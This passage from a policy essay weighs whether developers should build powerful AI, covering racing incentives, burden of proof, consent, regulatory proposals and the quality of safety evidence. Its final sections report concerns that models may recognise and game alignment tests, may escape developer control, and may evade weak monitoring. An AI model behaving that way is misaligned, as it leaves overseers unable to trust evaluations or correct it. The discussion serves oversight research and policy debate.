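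Their claim that racing provokes racing fills much of this gap. If we treat the payoffs in the third row as real quantities, and the rival is 50% likely to race whatever the country does, racing is worth 2 and refraining 1.5. But if the rival is 80% likely to race against a racing country and only 20% likely to race against one that refrains, racing is worth 1.4 and refraining 2.4, so refraining is better even without any gains from cooperation.

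They give two reasons for expecting rivals to respond like this. A country that races convinces others that mutual restraint is hopeless and that they must race too to avoid domination. A country that refrains can still discourage its rival through diplomacy or threats. They are unsure whether to recommend threats, which might include sabotaging data centres, because these could also start a war.

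In 2025 they thought the world was not yet in a race to AGI, because governments invested fairly little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many advanced models were open for anyone to download. They also cite research that found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writes that the Chinese fear American AI just as Americans fear Chinese AI, and that this fear encourages the Chinese government to go faster.

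This is plausible, but it doesn't show how strongly a rival would respond. A government may want powerful AI for its economy or its army whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless, but they think nobody can be certain of that. An objector who says "they will build it anyway" is making a prediction and should have to support it.

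### Trusting the most confident developer

So far this section has assumed that the careful developer is right to think she is more careful than her rivals. Her rivals may say the same about themselves. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general problem, the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on her own judgement of whether it would be good.

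Suppose five developers could each launch powerful AI now, and launching would be a mistake. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. No one has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen, because the most optimistic developer decides whether AI is launched, and that developer is especially likely to be wrong.

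Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than they would be on their own judgement. They could share their evidence, defer to the group's view, or act only if they still think it right after considering that others looked at the same question and held back. This gives an AI developer a reason to distrust the 10% estimate in the example. If two developers each have a 15% risk, but each believes its own risk is 10% and the other's is 20%, both might build to protect the world from the other. The total risk would then be about 28%.

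The curse matters less when someone will build regardless. One developer's restraint can't prevent a launch then, so she has to ask whether her own system would make things better or worse. The curse also works in reverse. If any one country could veto an agreement to build AI safely, the most pessimistic country would decide for everyone, and good projects might never start. An outside check on the developer's estimate of her own risk would still help in all these cases, because her argument for building first depends on being safer than her rivals.

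### Pausing to negotiate

The AI Futures Project proposes pausing, negotiating and resuming only if talks fail, which would test whether rivals will cooperate before anyone assumes they won't. Lifland argues that a domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small, contrary to what he takes Amodei to imply. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

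Lifland also estimates that the steps now under discussion would cause little delay. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors. Lifland's group projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the wait continued throughout the rapid phase of progress. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland calls the forecasts highly uncertain, but they suggest that a careful developer can take small precautions without giving its rivals much of an advantage.

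A real pause would give up more of the lead. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Suppose that successful talks would reduce the total risk to 5%, and that failed talks would use up enough of the lead to leave it at 30%. If building now would not change the rival's plans, and the risk would be 26%, talks are worth trying as long as they have at least about a 15% chance of success. If building now would make the rival give up, and the risk would be 10%, talks would need an 80% chance. The case for negotiating therefore depends, like the case for building first, on evidence about how the rival would respond.

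The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what successful talks might produce. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone could use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
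|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed freely |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Better methods also get more ability out of the same amount of computing every year, so models trained at the limit would become more capable.

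Verification would rely mainly on monitoring chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. The coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, intelligence work and unusual electricity use, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

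Counting chips would not be enough, because better software could also make AI more capable. The agreement would therefore ban some AI research, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. This seems the weakest part of the plan, since a few researchers with a good idea are much easier to hide than a data centre. Countries that broke the rules could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

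The paper admits that such an agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. There are a few signs of movement, such as White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

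However, even an imperfect agreement could change the calculation. In the original example, if the agreement reduced the rival's chance of building from 90% to below 50%, refraining would leave a risk of less than 10%. The careful developer should then refrain even if building first were certain to make the rival give up.

### If somebody else will build it anyway

Objectors often claim both that the world would miss out on a cure for cancer if a careful developer didn't build powerful AI and that China would build it regardless. But China's system could supply the cure too, unless it causes a catastrophe or its owners keep the benefits to themselves.

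The example can show how much the claims conflict. Suppose people get the benefits of powerful AI if someone builds it and no system causes a catastrophe, and the careful developer's choice does not affect the rival. The table gives the chance of each outcome, and any remaining probability is the chance that nobody builds powerful AI.

| Chance that the rival builds | Refrain: benefits | Refrain: catastrophe | Build: benefits | Build: catastrophe |
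|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 88% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 81% | 19% |
| 90% | 72% | 18% | 74% | 26% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 72% | 28% |

When the rival is unlikely to build, the careful developer faces the usual choice between large benefits and a large risk. Building raises the chance of the benefits by about 80 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by about 10. When the rival is 90% likely to build, building adds less than two points to the chance of the benefits and more than eight to the chance of catastrophe. When the rival is certain to build, a second system makes catastrophe more likely and the benefits less likely, because it is one more thing that could go wrong.

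An objector can use both claims if building first would stop the rival or make it safer, because building would then both protect the benefits and reduce the risk. But the objector would still need evidence about how the rival would respond, and listing diseases that AI might cure doesn't provide it.

The objector could also say that the benefits would be worth less if a rival built the AI. A rival company might charge more for its cures than a careful developer would, or an authoritarian government might use powerful AI to make its rule permanent. These are serious reasons to care who builds it, and probably what many supporters of an American lead have in mind. But they have little to do with cures arriving late, and they don't justify tolerating a high risk of losing control. As Bengio points out, if an uncontrolled superintelligence defeats humanity, it won't matter which political system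 anyone preferred.

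## Which side should have to prove its case?

Suppose a developer adds up the benefits, the background risk and the likely behaviour of her rivals, and finds that building and refraining have equal expected losses. If only expected value matters, she may do either. Many people would still think she should refrain, because someone who might kill people has to justify herself to them in a way that someone who merely fails to help them does not. On that view, builders have the burden of proof, so they should refrain if they can't make their case.

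Which side bears the burden of proof matters little when the evidence is clear, but it decides the outcome when neither side has much evidence, as is roughly the case with powerful AI.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1985), the philosopher Philippa Foot compared two cases in which a driver is hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. In the first, someone elsewhere also needs her help, and she has no time to stop for him. In the second, a man is trapped on the road, and she can reach the five only by driving over him. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people think she may leave the first man but may not drive over the second.

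A developer who builds an unsafe system kills people, whereas one who refrains lets people die of diseases that she did not cause. Suppose that the possible loss from building, L, equals the possible gain, G, but that a harm the developer causes counts w times as much as a harm she fails to prevent. The bar for building, meaning the required probability that the system is safe, is then w / (w + 1). It rises from 50% to 67% if w is 2, and to 91% if w is 10. A bar of 99% requires w to be 99, and Price's risk limit of one in 10 million requires w to be about 10 million.

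Foot's rescues suggest that w is more than 5. But many people who would not drive over one man to save five would do it to save a million, so they do not give unlimited weight to the harm they cause. The distinction can justify asking for better evidence from builders than from people who want to wait, but it falls far short of justifying Price's limit unless L is also much larger than G.

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think w should be 1. James Rachels supported this view with a pair of cases in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). One man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another goes in to do the same, finds that his cousin has slipped and is drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the man who watches is no better than the man who kills. That seems right, but both men want their cousins dead, and their malice may make any smaller difference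 between their acts hard to see. Foot's driver is a better model for AI developers, since she wants everyone to live.

AI also differs from Foot's example in that nearly everyone a launch might kill is also someone it might save, whereas the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue of the other five. Bostrom therefore compares launching to heart surgery. A surgeon whose operation fails has caused a death, but nobody asks her to show that the expected benefit was ten times the expected harm. She needs only the patient's permission and a reasonable chance of doing more good than harm. When the same people bear the risk and get the benefit, much of the case for a heavier burden of proof depends on whether they have agreed to the risk.

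A government that bans powerful AI stops other people from helping, whereas a company that chooses not to build it only fails to help. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments, because a government is always choosing between policies and has to answer for the deaths under each of them. On this view, officials who forbid powerful AI are as responsible for the deaths it would have prevented as officials who allow it are for a catastrophe it causes.

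Many readers will doubt that a ban on building powerful AI wrongs the people who die waiting for it, and with good reason. A police officer who stops Foot's driver from running over the trapped man has not killed the five people on the beach. Whether a ban wrongs those who die waiting depends on whether developers were entitled to build in the first place, and the burden of proof was supposed to help answer that question.

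Amodei's account of the risk gives another reason to place the burden of proof on companies like his. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, builders would be much more clearly at fault for a catastrophe than if it were a matter of luck. They would also be best able to reduce the risk and to show that they had.

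### Consent to risk and consent to delay

Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission to put them at risk, as a surgeon can ask her patient. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff start from this difficulty in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), a survey of the philosophical literature. Virtually everything people do puts someone else at some risk, so a right not to be put at risk without consent would forbid driving a car or lighting a stove in a block of flats. They call this the problem of paralysis.

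An alternative rule, allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, might let a factory poison a few neighbours to make its goods slightly cheaper for millions of customers. Some philosophers have turned instead to contractualism, which asks whether anyone affected could reasonably object to a principle that allows the risk. Hayenhjelm and Wolff find that contractualists have trouble stating their theories precisely, especially for risks that are new, uncertain and spread over very large numbers of people. The risk from powerful AI has all three of these features.

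Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more usable test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving passes fairly easily, because each driver endangers the others to about the same degree and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Powerful AI does worse, because a handful of companies would create the risk for everybody and their shareholders would get a large part of the profit. A developer could improve her case by ensuring that everyone shared in the cures and the wealth. She would then have to show both that the system is probably safe and that the people it endangers would gain from it.

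Objectors reply that consent matters for delay too, since a woman with two years to live has not agreed to a five-year pause. This is a fairly weak complaint against a developer for pausing. People normally need permission to put others at risk, but not to decline to take a risk that might help them. Drug companies often drop promising projects without asking the patients who might have benefited.

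The symmetric stakes objection is stronger against a ban. Governments sometimes accept that they should not stop a dying person from taking a risk she chooses. Under the US Right to Try Act of 2018, for example, some patients with life-threatening illnesses can take drugs that the FDA has not approved. But those patients risk only their own lives, whereas powerful AI cannot be launched in a way that exposes only volunteers to the risk.

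Neither building nor delaying has everyone's agreement, so a rule requiring unanimous agreement would forbid both. People can still decide together, through legislatures or a vote, and a fair decision of that kind would give some authority to either choice. But a majority can reverse a vote for delay the following year, as long as the pause can be undone, while it may never get the chance to reverse a vote for a launch. This difference supports a heavier burden of proof on builders, but not an infinite one, because the people who die during a delay will not get a chance to reconsider either.

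### The reversal test

An objector may suspect that all these arguments are rationalisations, and that people demand more proof from builders simply because they are used to a world without powerful AI. There is good evidence that people favour whatever they already have. In a 1991 study, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable power and one with frequent cuts. Asked to rank six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the customers with reliable power put their own arrangement first, as did 58% of those with unreliable power. In each group, fewer than 6% preferred the other group's arrangement.

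In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, and also bad to reduce it, has to explain why the present amount is about the best one. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence. Many people who oppose enhancing it would also be horrified by a proposal to lower it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were already the best one.

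Supporters of a ban think that AI much more capable than today's would be bad. Some of them would also prefer AI less capable than today's, and they pass Bostrom and Ord's test at once. Others would not, but they can reasonably explain why. People have already lived with today's models and know roughly what they do, while the next ones might be dangerous in new ways. Deleting the present models would also take away tools that many people rely on. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk and the losses caused by a change can be good reasons to keep things as they are, but they ask people to state those reasons.

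The test is more awkward for people who think the speed of AI progress is about right. Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, works well here. Suppose a breakthrough is about to make AI progress much faster, and governments could cancel out the effect by slowing the companies down. Someone who likes the present speed should want them to do so. Now suppose the breakthrough's effect turns out to be temporary. Once it fades, should governments lift the restrictions so that progress returns to its old speed? If she would rather keep them, she apparently thinks slower progress is better, so she had a reason to want restrictions before the breakthrough.

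Something like the first half of this story happened in 2026, when AI sped up AI research. Anyone who was content with the pace in the spring and opposed slowing down in the autumn should explain why both speeds were right. The same test can reveal an inconsistency in a cautious person's views. Suppose an earthquake destroyed the world's most advanced chip factories and set AI back five years. If she would not oppose rebuilding them quickly, she should explain why a deliberate five-year pause would be better than the accidental one.

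Another way to swap the default is to imagine that powerful AI already exists and has cured ageing. Researchers then discover a 5% chance that it will kill everyone this year. Shutting it down would remove the danger but also the cure. Someone who would leave it running, but would not launch it at the same risk if it did not yet exist, may be biased towards the status quo. Or she may hold the moral view that ending a treatment people depend on is worse than never starting one.

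The test cannot distinguish between these. It concerns judgements about which outcomes are better, so it does not apply to the objection that a launch would wrong people who never agreed to it. It also provides no estimate of L, G or the probability that a system is safe. And the status quo is ambiguous in this debate, because powerful AI does not exist yet but several companies are building it. Objectors can accuse supporters of a ban of being attached to the present world, and supporters can just as easily accuse objectors of being attached to present business practice.

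### Evidence about danger

Placing the burden on builders also has a practical justification, which would apply even if the two sides were morally equal. Developers know how they trained a model, what it did in testing and what went wrong, while outsiders know only what developers choose to tell them. Requiring developers to prove their case therefore encourages them to look for evidence and publish it, whereas requiring the government to prove danger gives developers a reason not to look too closely.

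American law puts the burden of proof on the seller in some industries and on the regulator in others. Since 1962, drug companies have had to show that a new drug works before they can sell it. For most chemicals already on the market, the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act left it to the Environmental Protection Agency to show an unreasonable risk. After ten years of work on asbestos, the agency banned most products containing it in 1989. A federal court struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail, and partly because it had not properly considered the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well. Someone raising the symmetric stakes objection could likewise point to the dangers of not building powerful AI. Although almost nobody doubted that asbestos caused cancer, the agency did not ban the last type in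 use until 2024.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts help to write, calls the problem for AI an "evidence dilemma". The 2026 edition explains that AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is a milder form of the symmetric stakes objection, applied to regulating AI instead of building it.

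The first edition, from January 2025, mentioned two ways to soften the dilemma. Some frameworks require new precautions whenever evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The report presented these together, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. If no evidence appears either way, a developer can go ahead under the first kind of framework but has to wait under the second.

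Casper and colleagues think the dilemma is much less serious for process rules, which limit how developers do their work, than for substantive rules, which limit what they can do with their systems. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that knowing too little about AI risks is a reason to adopt process rules that make developers register their models, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessments, and report incidents.

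They list 15 such measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI safety institute that they thought might soon close. They think the worst the measures are likely to cause is some unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible" compared with the risks.

This fits the decision theory well. A rule that does little harm if it proves unnecessary needs little evidence to justify it, and it is more valuable if it also produces evidence. They also give reasons to distrust the existing evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, familiar harms are easier to measure than new ones, and a system can work well for a long time before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the flight that killed its crew.

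But the concession about substantive rules means that Casper and colleagues give little support to the Statement on Superintelligence, since a ban on superintelligence is about as substantive as a rule can be. Their argument shows that governments should not demand strong proof of danger before asking questions, but not that governments can forbid a technology that might save millions of lives without such proof. To justify a ban, supporters need estimates of the losses both with and without it.

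### What would a government have to show?

Two proposals linked to Anthropic, from October and November 2026, answer this question differently. Politico published the earlier one, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by showing a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

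The thresholds for damage are low for this debate, since a disaster that kills 51 people is far short of extinction. Imminence is much harder to show, because a model that helps design a dangerous successor may not pose a threat this month. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits the draft for its provisions on automated research and escaped models, but argues that it would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model.

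The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. His complaint is slightly unfair, because the department would first have to show a risk of serious harm. But after that, the only harm the draft would require the judge to consider is the harm from blocking the model. People who accuse safety campaigners of ignoring forgone benefits should object just as strongly to this omission.

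Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly blocking a model for a few months does 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing it does 50. A court that weighed both errors should block the model if the chance that it is dangerous is at least 1/51, or about 2%. The draft uses the word "risk", so a judge could in principle accept a chance that small. But a judge who had to be satisfied that the risk was imminent, and who had to give weight to the developer's losses, would probably require a considerably higher chance.

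The main rival to Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on a court. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with support from both parties. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill, outside verifiers would have to check the most powerful models, and if one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The government would license the verifiers and set their standards. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

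After the criticism, Anthropic said that it would rewrite the section overriding state laws. Amodei's November essay then proposed something considerably stronger. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or begin using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
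2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
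5. The law would moderate how quickly AI's abilities advance across the industry.

The government would still have to find that a model was too dangerous, but it would no longer have to show that disaster was imminent. An agency could decide this through a defined administrative process. As Mowshowitz notes with approval, Amodei also wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

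When liability rests on negligence, the injured person usually has to prove that the company was careless. That may work for a faulty product, but no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe, and nobody could sue after extinction. Amodei himself thinks liability is not enough to ensure safety.

| Rule | Who has to make a case | What they have to show | What happens if they can't |
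|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | People who want to build | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody builds |
| Amodei's November proposals | A government agency | An unacceptable risk to the public | Building continues, after any waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act | An attorney general | Grounds to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous | The release goes ahead |
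| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds | The release goes ahead |

### Fourteen days

The speed limit is the one part of Amodei's plan that would restrain a developer without anyone having to prove anything. It might be the 60-to-90-day wait already mentioned, which an agency could make much longer. Anthropic has adopted a short version on its own, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable.

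In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait per model generation close to worthless. He supposes that AI would be beyond anyone's control six generations after self-improvement takes off. Six waits come to 84 days, so the policy would delay this by less than three months. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

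The arithmetic is fair, and Häggström says six generations may be too many. The principle is less helpful than it looks, because Amodei does not accept that he is on course to destroy the world, and rivals might use the time to catch up. A better criticism is that Anthropic has promised to wait, but not that the model will pass any test before the wait ends. In the three-option example, a wait in which the developer learned nothing was worth slightly less than building at once. The two-week wait would be more valuable if outside evaluators used it to examine the model and could extend it.

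Anthropic has also accepted a longer delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic made a real sacrifice without proof of danger, but it chose the length of the delay and will decide when the work is good enough.

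Dave Karpf objected to that kind of arrangement in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He argued that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them, and that evaluators inside AI companies would either earn far less than the people they checked or depend on the industry for their pay. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection by asking for a legal requirement and saying that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, but Karpf's question about pay is still reasonable.

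### How good is the evidence of safety?

The best safety evidence a company has produced, and outsiders' responses to it, can show how these rules would work in practice. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The report rates it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has failed to notice. If a model did have such a flaw, the report rates Anthropic's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models not having this flaw.

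Four claims support the "very unlikely" grade, covering Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its tests of their alignment. None of these gets a stronger grade than "unlikely", and two get only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks would miss a serious flaw 30% of the time. All four would miss it in about 0.8% of cases if they fail independently, but in 30% if they always fail together.

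A shared failure is plausible. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that the whole industry lacks settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

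METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training counted for much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

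A method that might miss danger gives little reassurance when it finds none. If a test passes 90% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones, someone who was 50% confident that a system was safe should be only about 56% confident after it passes. If the test passed only 20% of unsafe systems, as in the earlier example, that figure would be about 82%.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much better access for its next project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models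 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public saw less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

That worry is reasonable, and it makes the burden of proof harder to meet, because a developer cannot create a broad scientific consensus with evidence that scientists are not allowed to see. The Statement's rule would therefore require Anthropic to stop well short of superintelligence. Anthropic's own October draft would let it continue on the same evidence, because a government could hardly show that a catastrophe is imminent when METR's best guess is that the risk is low.

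METR's main reason for reassurance, that models cannot do much, will also stop applying, because powerful AI is by definition capable of most intellectual work. A burden of proof that shifts as models improve would account for this. While a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, regulators could reasonably have to show why it should not go ahead. Once a model is capable of causing one, the developer would have to show that its safeguards and training are good enough, which is the part of the argument that METR found weakest.
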